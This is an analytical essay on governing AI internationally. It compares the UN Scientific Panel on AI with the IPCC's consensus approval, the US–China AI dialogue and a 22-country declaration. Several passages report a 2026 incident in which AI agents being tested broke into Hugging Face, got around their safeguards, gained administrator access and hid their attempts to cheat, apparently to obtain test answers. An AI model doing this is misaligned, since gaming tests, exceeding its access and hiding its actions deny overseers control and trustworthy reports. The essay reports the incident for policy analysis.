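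The IPCC and IPBES already have universal membership, yet they still struggle to include local knowledge. For a briefing by IIED (2026), a London research institute, researchers interviewed nine authors from the two bodies who had worked with Indigenous knowledge, to find out why meaningful engagement "remains elusive". Their recommendations include involving Indigenous people from the time an assessment's questions are chosen and respecting their control over their own data. Neither depends on how many governments belong. Well-placed researchers and a way for communities to submit evidence are more useful for including local knowledge than additional government delegates.

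### Should those who bear the risks have a say?

At the UN's annual gathering in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", nor simply receive standards they had little part in shaping. Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize warned that poorly governed AI could displace workers, expose critical systems and leave developing countries dependent on others' rules. Secretary-General António Guterres said developing countries should have an equal voice on AI and on climate change. In the Straits Times report of these speeches, nobody asks for government seats on the UN Panel.

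One argument for giving every government a seat is that people who may lose jobs or have their data misused because of decisions made in California or Beijing have a claim to be heard, even if they know nothing about machine learning. This is a moral argument, so it doesn't depend on showing that wide participation improves the report.

But the claim applies most directly to rules. The UN Panel makes no rules, and a majority of governments cannot make a finding true by voting for it. The Group of 77 made roughly this distinction in January 2025, when it asked that states' priorities be central to the Global Dialogue and that the Panel keep states better informed. A month later, it also asked for a plenary in the Panel.

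Even a scientific body has to make choices that science can't settle, such as whether a yearly report gives more space to the loss of control over advanced AI or to job losses in call centres. Each option suits different countries. Independent experts can choose fairly, but nobody elected them, and a government can't instruct them. The case for a government role looks strongest in the choice of questions.

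Governments represent the people at risk imperfectly. Some are not accountable to voters, and one vote per state gives an island of 10,000 people the same weight as India. Supporters usually reply that the UN already works this way and has no better method of consulting whole populations.

### Does taking part build expertise?

China told the Assembly in February 2026 that the Panel should treat building countries' capacity in AI as a "core issue", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Group of 77 had asked in March 2025 for fellowships or training programmes, citing the IPCC's scholarships and similar schemes at IPBES. The resolution includes neither fellowships nor training programmes, but it says the Panel's work will help improve capacity-building and encourages other UN bodies to take it into account.

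People learn from writing assessments. Twenty years after a large UN-backed study of the world's ecosystems, Bennett, Reid and colleagues conclude in *The future of Global Environmental Assessments* that such projects have spread knowledge, changed the course of research and furthered many careers. The benefit goes mainly to those who do the work, so it depends on how many places there are for authors. The UN Panel has far fewer places than the IPCC, and many went to people who were already prominent. It can involve more people only through working groups and informal consultation with outsiders.

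A government seat can also train officials. An IPCC member has to name an office to deal with the panel, find someone able to comment on drafts and brief a delegate. In a ministry with no AI specialist, similar duties might require someone to read the research for the first time. The ministry might equally send a standard reply without reading it.

### Could governments bend the science?

The main objection is that governments would use their seats to protect their interests. A state that exports surveillance systems could try to weaken a passage about them, and a state with large AI companies could try to weaken a passage on evidence of harm. Rahimi-Midani warns that if political bargaining overrides scientific merit, the UN Panel could become another arena for state influence.

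Defenders of the IPCC model reply that governments negotiate the summary, while experts, as Oweke notes, control the evidence and the drafting of the full reports. A delegation that gets an inconvenient sentence removed from the summary can't remove the chapter behind it, so any journalist or scientist can compare the two.

This is a good reply to the fear of falsified science, but it covers less than it seems to. Ministers mostly read the summary, and few people check a summary against thousands of pages. A government may also influence an assessment before anyone has written a word, by narrowing the outline or nominating sympathetic authors. For AI the comparison would be harder still, because much of the evidence sits inside companies, and outsiders would have trouble telling a political deletion from a commercial secret. Oweke, who is broadly sympathetic to a government role, concedes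 that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. (Approval also takes time, which matters more for AI.)

Keeping governments out doesn't free the Panel from pressure either. In June 2026 the EU asked the co-chairs how the Panel manages conflicts of interest in practice, given its members' ties to companies, AI laboratories and national research institutes. It added that members' employers should have no access to the Panel's internal deliberations. Governments also worried about the UN. Oweke says UN agencies compete for donors' money and for mandates on AI, sometimes by giving governments self-serving advice, so states confined the UN to administrative and logistical support.

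A plenary might even protect independence in one respect, because it sets the rules on matters such as conflicts of interest and a separate bureau applies them. The Assembly couldn't agree on detailed principles for the UN Panel and passed what Oweke calls a "vague resolution", so the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules and apply them to their own colleagues. They can act quickly, but if someone accuses a member of bias, no outside body has set the standard for judging the case. But a plenary could loosen the rules as easily as tighten them.

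### Which rights would a seat have to include?

The Group of 77's request combined several rights that a body could grant separately: to nominate experts, propose questions, comment on drafts and approve the text. Approval carries most of the risk of interference. The arguments for inclusion also support it least, unless governments feel ownership only of what they have approved, as some defenders of the IPCC believe.

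The right to comment would do more. Governments would see a draft before publication, and they could tell from the written answer to each comment whether the authors had taken it seriously. The UN Panel offers much less. According to a UN transcript, its co-chairs presented their work and heard governments' views at an informal briefing on 19 June 2026, chaired by General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock. The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* twelve days later, so its members could hardly have changed much in response.

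A fair spread of expert seats would meet most of the need for local knowledge, and adding seats would meet much of the need for training. But expert seats don't give governments a say over which questions the body studies. Forty seats also can't cover every country, so some governments would still receive reports that none of their own experts helped write.

During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford University, proposed an advisory council of 40 member states beside a committee of experts. The council would have given governments a formal channel without a full plenary, but 153 of them would have had no seat at any one time. If its seats had rotated every three years, like those on the Panel, it would have taken about 15 years for every country to have a turn.

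## How much time does approval by all governments take?

Governments usually need one to two weeks to approve an IPCC summary line by line, at the end of a cycle of five to seven years. Scientists spend most of that cycle writing and reviewing, and would need much of that time even if no governments were members. But governments also control the reports' outlines and publication dates, and they have been arguing about the dates of the seventh assessment since January 2024.

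### From outline to approval

The seventh cycle began in July 2023, when the plenary elected a new Bureau. Experts then drafted outlines for three main reports, on the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. The plenary has to agree the outlines before anyone starts writing. It did so in Hangzhou about 19 months after the election, according to the Hungarian news report *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (Portfolio, 2025).

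Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, complained that delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" in the working documents. This probably did less damage than it sounds, because an outline only lists topics and, as *Governmental approval* notes, leaves authors a good deal of freedom in how they treat each one.

Authors then work without governments until the second draft, and the length of this stage depends on the science, because they have thousands of studies to read. Youba Sokona, an energy expert from Mali and a former IPCC vice-chair, estimates that one main report takes about four years from the first call for experts, and thinks a few months could be cut without harm.

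The rules in the IPCC's *Appendix II* set the length of reviews. Experts normally get eight weeks to comment on a first draft, and never less than six. All governments comment on the second draft at the same time, so a larger membership doesn't lengthen the review, although it gives the authors more comments to answer. Under the same rules, co-chairs should try to avoid asking governments to review two reports at once, or to review any during the UN climate negotiations. A ministry with one climate specialist needs that protection, but it makes the process take longer.

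Governments approve the summary last. They have little time to prepare, because the final draft often reaches them only a day or even an hour before the session, according to the book chapter *Politics of Approval*. That presumably favours delegations that bring many experts.

At the session, a co-chair puts one sentence at a time on a screen. Delegates ask for changes, the authors say whether the evidence supports them, and the co-chair moves on when nobody objects. If delegates can't agree, a smaller group works on the passage with the authors and brings a new version back to the plenary. The authors then adjust the long report wherever its wording no longer matches the summary. Finally, governments accept the long report. Under the definition in IPCC (2018), acceptance means only that the report gives a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view".

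The sessions for the three main reports of the sixth assessment were held online in 2021 and 2022 because of the pandemic. Each lasted about two weeks, longer than most earlier sessions. Two weeks is about 1 per cent of the four years that Sokona estimates for a report. In return, all governments recognise the approved findings as a factual basis, according to *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* on the Austrian site News.at.

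The rule that all governments must agree affects the time needed more than the number of governments does. A session ends when the last objector gives way, so a body of 20 governments with one determined objector could take as long as a body of 195. A larger membership mainly makes it more likely that there will be such an objector.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The plenary normally agrees a timetable in "a matter of minutes", according to Robert Vautard, a French co-chair, in Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). But for this cycle, governments decided in Istanbul in January 2024 that the synthesis report would appear by late 2029, after the three main reports, and left the dates of those three open (Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*).

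The dates matter because governments will review progress under the Paris Agreement in November 2028. The co-chairs proposed finishing all three reports by September 2028, a date Vautard says they based on the workload, not the summit. If the reports come later, negotiators will have to rely on reports from 2021 and 2022.

Many rich countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want the reports in 2028. In an October 2026 letter, ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries criticised those with "entrenched interests", according to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus want the second and third reports in 2029 (Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026)). China and Kenya have also resisted the earlier date.

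Several of these governments export oil or gas. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor from Sweden, told Reuters that some countries were using the debate as a "stalling tactic". Russia's economy ministry replied that fitting the reports to UN negotiations threatens the IPCC's independence. The ministry has a point, since politicians shouldn't choose a scientific body's deadlines. But the co-chairs say they didn't choose the date to suit the summit, and a delay into 2029 would help some governments politically as much as an earlier date would help others.

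Governments met in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026 and failed to agree for the sixth time in a row. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the session without a timetable or a budget. The delegates resumed online on 1 December and agreed the 2027 budget early on 4 December, which lets work continue on all the planned reports. They put off the decision on the timetable until the next in-person plenary, in Singapore in March 2027, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

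By then governments will have spent more than three years arguing over a difference of perhaps one year. They have agreed stopgap measures that let authors keep working, so the dispute has delayed the IPCC less than it might seem. It would do more damage if the reports missed the 2028 review, which a government can bring about without disputing any of the science.

### Would a faster timetable shut out poorer countries?

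Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which covers UN environmental talks, reported from the previous year's plenary in Lima that governments on both sides of the dispute say they want more authors and delegates from developing countries. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive".

Her side bases its argument on how the IPCC selects evidence. Each report has a cut-off date, and authors leave studies published later to the next assessment. Researchers in poorer countries often struggle to publish in time, and some can't easily take leave from their jobs for unpaid IPCC work. A later cut-off would let authors include more of these researchers' studies. AFP reports a related argument that governments of developing countries need more time to digest thousands of pages of technical findings.

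Sokona disagrees, in an article he adapted from a letter he wrote with 39 other IPCC authors from developing countries. He says inclusion comes from deliberate effort, such as building networks of southern scholars, arranging special issues of journals and holding regional meetings. He also argues that the 2028 review will lose one of its main sources of southern perspectives if the reports miss it.

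Sokona seems right about the authors, since a researcher who can't afford fieldwork in 2027 probably won't be able to afford it a year later either. The IPCC has also made progress in including people from developing economies and economies in transition without a longer timetable. They make up just over half the lead authors and editors for the seventh assessment.

Governments' need for reading time is a stronger argument for delay, but there are other ways to meet it. In Addis Ababa, Zambia suggested keeping the 2028 date while avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions. The least developed countries, which probably have the most trouble finding reviewers, are among those pressing for 2028. Inclusion may well be Kenya's real concern, but it seems unlikely to be Saudi Arabia's main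 one.

Long disputes also exclude people. The Hangzhou plenary ran over by more than a day (Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*). The Addis Ababa plenary overran too, which was difficult for small delegations and vulnerable countries whose representatives needed to fly home.

### Three speeds

| Output | Time taken | Governments' part before publication |
|---|---|---|
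| IPCC assessment | Five to seven years for a full cycle; about four for one main report | Agree the outline, comment on drafts, approve the summary line by line |
| IPBES assessment | About three years | Similar, including line-by-line approval of the summary |
| UN Panel's preliminary report | 17 weeks, from the first meeting on 3 March 2026 to 1 July | One informal briefing, 12 days before publication |
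| UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach | About ten weeks after the breach | No formal part |

The IPBES figure comes from Oweke, who puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years. Governments also approve IPBES summaries in a plenary, so universal membership doesn't in itself require six years. An IPBES assessment is closer in scope to one IPCC report than to a whole cycle, so the gap between the two bodies for comparable work is about a year.

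The UN Panel works quickly partly because it does less than the IPCC. The text of the Panel's first report ends on page 46, whereas an IPCC assessment runs to thousands of pages. The Panel also had to finish by the opening of the Global Dialogue on 6 July. Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they were in "a race against time" (United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

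The Panel can also publish briefs on particular subjects between its annual reports. In June 2026 the EU told the co-chairs that AI was moving faster than annual reporting and asked what they could publish in between (United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026)).

The following month, from 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to their test. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published detailed accounts on 26 August, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The Panel's brief on the incident followed on 21 September, less than four weeks later.

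The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory" (Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*). The newspaper also reports a call to shift governance from models alone to what agents do, which comes close to policy advice. If governments had needed to approve the brief by consensus, any one of them could have delayed it over that passage, and the Panel would probably not have published it within ten weeks.

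### How quickly AI findings date

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the strongest models.

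The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch published a corrected problem set in June 2026, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The errors may have lowered the early score, but they are very unlikely to explain most of a rise of more than 90 points.

The rise took 14 months, which is less than a quarter of the shortest IPCC cycle and less time than the IPCC took between electing its Bureau and agreeing on its outlines. If an IPCC-style body for AI had started work in July 2025 and moved at the IPCC's pace, its governments might still have been discussing the outline when the test stopped being useful.

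A yearly report has this problem too, but less so. The preliminary report cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, systems would handle tasks three to eight times as long within a year. Ressa said at the launch that the Panel's numbers ran through May, which already felt "like a while ago" (United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*). In June, after that cutoff, an American export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. The government lifted the order the night before the launch, where a journalist asked about it.

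Other findings stay current for longer. The Panel reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and a share that large is unlikely to change much in a year. Even a panel that writes quickly has to wait for some evidence. Bengio told journalists that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, during which the systems keep improving. A slow assessment would therefore matter less for findings about jobs than for findings about what the latest models can do.

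### What the UN Panel gave up for speed

Governments did not approve any part of the preliminary report. Bengio said people who had seen the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary had advised the Panel to keep science apart from policy. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the findings.

The Panel also gave up most outside review. Its members split into seven working groups, met for three days in Madrid in April and held over 60 virtual meetings. According to Ressa, they wrote the report in about a month and a half. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and a smaller editorial group settled urgent questions. This was a serious internal check, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which was still to come.

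An eight-week expert review like the IPCC's would have taken almost half of the 17 weeks between the Panel's first meeting and publication. Two such rounds would have left one week for everything else. So leaving governments out of the process would not have been enough to meet the deadline. The Panel also had to do without the kind of review that scientists value. According to Oweke, its briefs receive even less scrutiny than its annual reports.

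Bengio told the General Assembly that the first report could not be comprehensive, and the Panel called it preliminary for that reason. The Panel plans to publish its first full annual report in time for the next Global Dialogue, in May 2027 (beSpacific's *UN* (2026)).

Reaching consensus also took time and narrowed the findings, even without government approval. Ressa said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". IPCC authors face similar pressure and must then defend the result before governments.

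### Criticism of the preliminary report

A week after publication, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not shown how it protects its independence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) say in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the members did not explain how they weighed evidence, chose priorities or decided what to write when they disagreed.

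The last point is the most serious, because the Panel's job is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The report states that it represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. It lists subjects where the evidence is too thin for firm conclusions, such as the effects on jobs, but a gap in the evidence is different from a dispute between experts. At the launch, Bengio described one such dispute, between researchers who think AI progress has reached a plateau and others who expect rapid growth to continue. Governments planning for the next five years would want to know how the 40 members divide on this.

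Tucker and colleagues also ask why the report puts so much weight on the most advanced AI and catastrophic risks, and so little on the everyday harms of existing systems. They don't doubt the members' integrity, but they note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the most prominent members. Without a published method, readers can't tell whether the Panel judged these subjects most important or had more experts on them. This is a particular problem for an open body, because countries that mostly use simpler AI systems may conclude that their concerns came second.

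The complaint about evidence is fair in general, but somewhat overstated. The Panel warns against relying on companies' tests of their own products, then uses benchmark scores and forecasts that Tucker and colleagues call "developer-produced and developer-adjacent". But the estimate of how fast task lengths are doubling comes from researchers at METR, which doesn't build the models. There is little other evidence on many questions about the newest systems, and the Panel could reasonably use such sources if it stated how far it trusted each one.

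Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether states can filter the Panel's findings. The report is fairly clear that they cannot, since the Panel had full discretion over the content. States may have more influence over the agenda. The report says the Panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", but doesn't explain whether it could refuse one. Tucker and colleagues also object that the reports have to appear in time for the Global Dialogue, on a political calendar the Panel doesn't control. Russia has made a similar objection to finishing the IPCC's reports before the 2028 climate review.

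As UN experts on mission, members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The report lists the Panel's donors but not individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish full declarations of interests and set up a standing committee that can exclude members from work where they have a conflict. They also want published meeting summaries and answers to outside experts' comments.

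Writing down its method and listing interests would take the Panel very little time. Outside review would take longer, but the Panel has about ten months between its first report and the May 2027 Dialogue, which is enough for at least one review round as long as the IPCC's.

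## What is gained and lost by negotiating with a few decisive states first?

The UN Panel saved time by keeping governments away from its text. Another way is to start with only the governments that an AI agreement can't do without, chiefly those of the United States and China, and let others join later.

### The case for a small group

The best-known defence of this approach is *Minilateralism* (2009), an essay by Moisés Naím, a former Venezuelan trade minister who was then editor of Foreign Policy. Governments had not concluded a worldwide trade deal since 1994, and he thought it foolish to keep trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree. He proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem. For climate change he put the number at about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced about 75 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. He expected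 the countries left out to call this undemocratic, and replied that any of them could join later if they accepted the original group's rules.

Some simple arithmetic supports him. If n governments must all consent, and each consents with probability p, they all consent with probability p to the power n. When p is 99 per cent, two governments agree 98 per cent of the time, 20 governments 82 per cent of the time and 193 governments 14 per cent of the time. (Real governments often follow a bloc or a powerful neighbour, so the odds for large groups are better than this.)

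A small group of rivals can be less likely to agree than a larger group of friends. By the same formula, two governments that each have a 50 per cent chance of accepting a deal will both accept it only 25 per cent of the time, while twenty governments that each have a 95 per cent chance will all accept it 36 per cent of the time. Naím suggested that the G20 countries, with about 85 per cent of the world economy, could make a trade deal among themselves and open it to others, but seventeen years later they haven't done so.

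Negotiating with a few decisive states first looks more promising for AI than for trade because so few countries matter. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) that the main chokepoints are computing power, cloud services, and the development and deployment of models. A few firms in a few countries control them. A rule on advanced AI that both the United States and China followed would cover nearly all the leading developers.

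An agreement on chips would need a slightly larger group, since Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones on machines from the Netherlands. Taiwan isn't a UN member, so a body open to every UN member would still leave it out. China would presumably object to Taiwan's presence in a smaller group too.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of other international regimes to consider the related question of whether one international organisation should govern AI or many separate bodies should share the work. A single organisation has more political weight, and it suits small states that can't afford to send people to a dozen meetings. But central institutions can be slow and hard to change, and strict rules discourage governments from joining. They concluded that the result would depend on the design, and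 that locking in a bad design could be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

Their argument partly supports small groups, because two states can probably agree on stricter terms than 193 can. It also suggests a drawback that Naím does not address. If governments handle each AI problem in a different small group, the countries with the most diplomats will have the most influence, and a poor country may struggle even to find out what each group is discussing.

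### Why the United States opposed the UN Panel and China backed it

The United States voted against the Panel's members in February 2026. According to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US Mission to the UN, explained the vote by calling the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said the UN had no business dictating AI governance. She said the United States would speed up innovation and support "like-minded nations" that worked together, but would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way".

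Most of these objections are about rules, which the Panel doesn't make, and a government gives up no authority by reading its reports. An American official could reply that scientific reports often lead to rules, as the IPCC's first report did for the climate convention, so a government that dislikes the likely rules has reason to object early. The complaint about transparency is stronger, since governments could only accept or reject a finished list. Still, its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, so most of the like-minded nations evidently didn't share America's objections.

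China voted for the Panel and presents the UN as the proper place for AI governance. In late September a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether talks between China and the United States would be a sufficient framework for the world. He replied that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to Washington, as Xinhua reported in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, later urged countries not to form exclusive groups or set up ideological barriers in AI, according to UA.News' *China urges against blocs in AI development*.

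China gives up little by taking this position, because the Panel covers only non-military AI and can't demand anything from Chinese companies. Supporting the Panel also aligns China with most developing countries, which make up the majority in the Assembly. A dialogue between two governments is also an exclusive group, even if Beijing describes it differently.

The American position is similarly inconsistent. Seven months after warning about the influence of authoritarian governments, the United States agreed to regular talks on AI with China. It therefore seems to object less to dealing with China than to forums where other states can outvote it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio expressed the general attitude in November when he said, "We don't work for the global order," as IANS reported in *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

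### The US–China dialogue

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The present talks began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

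After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ in small ways. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue and expected the exchange "in November". ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks don't only concern systems that are cleverer than people.)

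On 10 November two members of Trump's cabinet described the talks differently. Bessent said the dialogue would let the two countries share methods of testing AI and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rubio said each side had heard the other's perspective in conversations "at a technical level", and that he had nothing to announce.

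Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major operation without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). They would first have to settle which operations count as major and how much a person must do to be "involved".

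The leaders did issue a written declaration with Russia that day, stating that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Diplomats have known that sentence since the 1980s, which must have made it easier to sign, but no comparable statement yet exists for AI.

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that China and the United States had confirmed 27 November as the date of their next AI dialogue. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the meeting as due that month. It proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Whether the delegations met on the 27th remains unconfirmed.

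The United States and China remained rivals throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). On 20 November Trump said that the two countries could set safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington appeared to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. He was speaking to a Chinese state newspaper, but Bessent had also argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

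By the last week of November, the two governments had held one formal dialogue, agreed to create an incident channel and reached a spoken understanding about military AI. The UN Panel had published a report and a brief. The comparison favours the Panel, which started earlier and has the easier job. Two governments that trust each other's warnings could also do more in an emergency than any report. But the first months of the dialogue don't suggest that two competing governments move quickly.

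### Starting with willing states

On 21 September 2026, four days before the White House announced the dialogue, 22 countries adopted a declaration on the sidelines of the General Assembly. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had led the effort. The countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to the news agency dpa-AFX. They asked UN members to build on existing international bodies and to explore creating a new institution. It would set standards, make it possible to verify that states follow them, and bring governments together when AI systems pass certain levels of capability.

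Here the founding members are the states that want an agreement, whether or not they have much power over AI. Nobody has to persuade a rival, which is the main difficulty in the US–China talks. The 22 also asked for much more, including verification, than Washington and Beijing have publicly discussed.

However, 22 states are only about one in nine UN members, and neither Finland nor Norway is home to a leading AI developer. The group could write standards quickly, but it would need information from companies in other countries to learn that a system had passed a certain level of capability.

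Governments often find it easier to support limits on things they don't have. Chesterman notes this in the talks on autonomous weapons, which government experts have held under a UN weapons convention since 2017 with little progress. The states most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. A declaration by willing states may therefore reflect support from countries that would give up little.

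The declaration can still be useful. Guterres welcomed it and repeated its call for an institution, so an idea that began with 22 governments has now been put to all 193 UN member states. If an accident frightened the larger powers, they would have a proposal to start from. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions have usually needed a crisis, citing the League of Nations and the United Nations. On this view, preparing a text in advance is one of the more valuable things small and middle-sized countries can do.

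### What happens when a decisive state refuses

| Route | Parties | Results by late November 2026 | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | One formal dialogue, a plan for an incident channel, and a spoken understanding on military AI | Either government |
| Declaration led by Finland and Norway | 22 governments | A text that asks UN members to consider a new institution | No single government, but it depends on others to act |
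| UN Panel | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed | A preliminary report and a brief on the Hugging Face breach | A majority in the Assembly, or a lack of money or evidence |

The United States could quickly end its dialogue with China on its own. When it opposed the Panel in February, the Panel carried on because the Assembly votes by majority. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, the American objection might have prevented the appointments altogether. A body with very few members usually gives each of them a veto, but a body open to all countries doesn't have to.

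Small groups are also vulnerable to changes of government. The Geneva talks of 2024 took place in the last year of the Biden administration, and when the subject came up again in 2026, different officials handled it as part of a negotiation about tariffs. If the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue could easily end too. A larger membership gives a body some protection. The IPCC, for example, has continued its work since the American government stopped taking part.

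A body may survive a state's refusal and still have no effect on that state. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, made this objection to the UN's plans soon after the Assembly approved them. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) argues that the UN can't enforce its resolutions, so they would be "effectively impotent" if the United States or China withdrew. The article also predicts that international bodies that work by consensus will be too slow for AI.

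The Panel's quick first report counts against AEI's prediction about speed, but the prediction may still hold for bodies in which governments negotiate. The point about enforcement seems correct, but it matters much more for some kinds of agreement than for others.

### Agreeing on facts and agreeing on rules

A scientific finding is valid whether or not decisive states approve it. If 40 experts establish that a safeguard fails half the time, it fails just as often in countries that voted against the experts. A panel does need evidence from powerful states, and in AI much of that evidence belongs to companies.

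In its brief on the Hugging Face breach, the Panel was able to describe how the agents got around their safeguards, gained administrator access and hid their attempts to cheat, even though OpenAI and Hugging Face are American companies and the US government had opposed the Panel's membership. According to dpa-AFX, the Panel also reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, the same figures METR had published in August.

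The Panel could do without Washington because OpenAI and METR had chosen to publish. If they hadn't, the Panel would have had little to analyse and no power to demand more. Guterres encouraged experts from leading laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage with the Panel's work, but the UN can do little more than invite them.

American membership might not have solved this problem. Chesterman describes an arrangement in which the US government examines some advanced models before release, but companies take part voluntarily and the government classifies its benchmarking process. A government with such results could share them with a panel, one trusted ally, or nobody. For findings about the newest systems, the cooperation of perhaps half a dozen companies matters more than a government's vote, though a hostile government could still discourage its companies from helping.

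China and the United States could also agree on facts between themselves, such as which tests reveal dangerous AI abilities. This would be useful, and they might exchange results that neither would publish. But other countries would have no particular reason to believe what the two strongest competitors had agreed in private. Indian officials doubted even the early climate assessments, which gave them less reason for distrust.

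Rules are different because they work only if the right people follow them. If 191 governments agreed to limit the training of the most powerful models but the United States and China did not, the limit would apply to almost nobody who trains them. Companies might also move work to the countries with the fewest restrictions, which is one reason Chesterman gives for eventually making an AI regime global. An incident channel is an even clearer case, since it is useful only if it includes the governments whose companies cause the incidents.

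Some rules need decisive states more than others. Any government can decide what companies may sell or use in its own market, as the European Union did with its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for the United States. A Kenyan ministry can set conditions for software that decides on loans or welfare payments. Decisive states are needed most for rules on how companies develop models or how armies use them.

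The case for starting with a few states is much weaker for a scientific assessment than for rules on developing advanced AI. Two reluctant governments could make everyone else's agreement on such rules nearly pointless. But a scientific panel that doesn't need governments' approval gains little speed by excluding most of them, and it loses some of the trust that leads other countries to use its findings.

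### What terms do late joiners get?

Countries can join Naím's small groups later, but only on the founders' terms. This is the main objection for many developing countries, and the Congolese foreign minister raised it at the Security Council in September. A bargain between the United States and China could go further and limit what other countries may build or buy. Trump said in November, according to Global Times, that he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, and governments that had hoped for one had no say in this.

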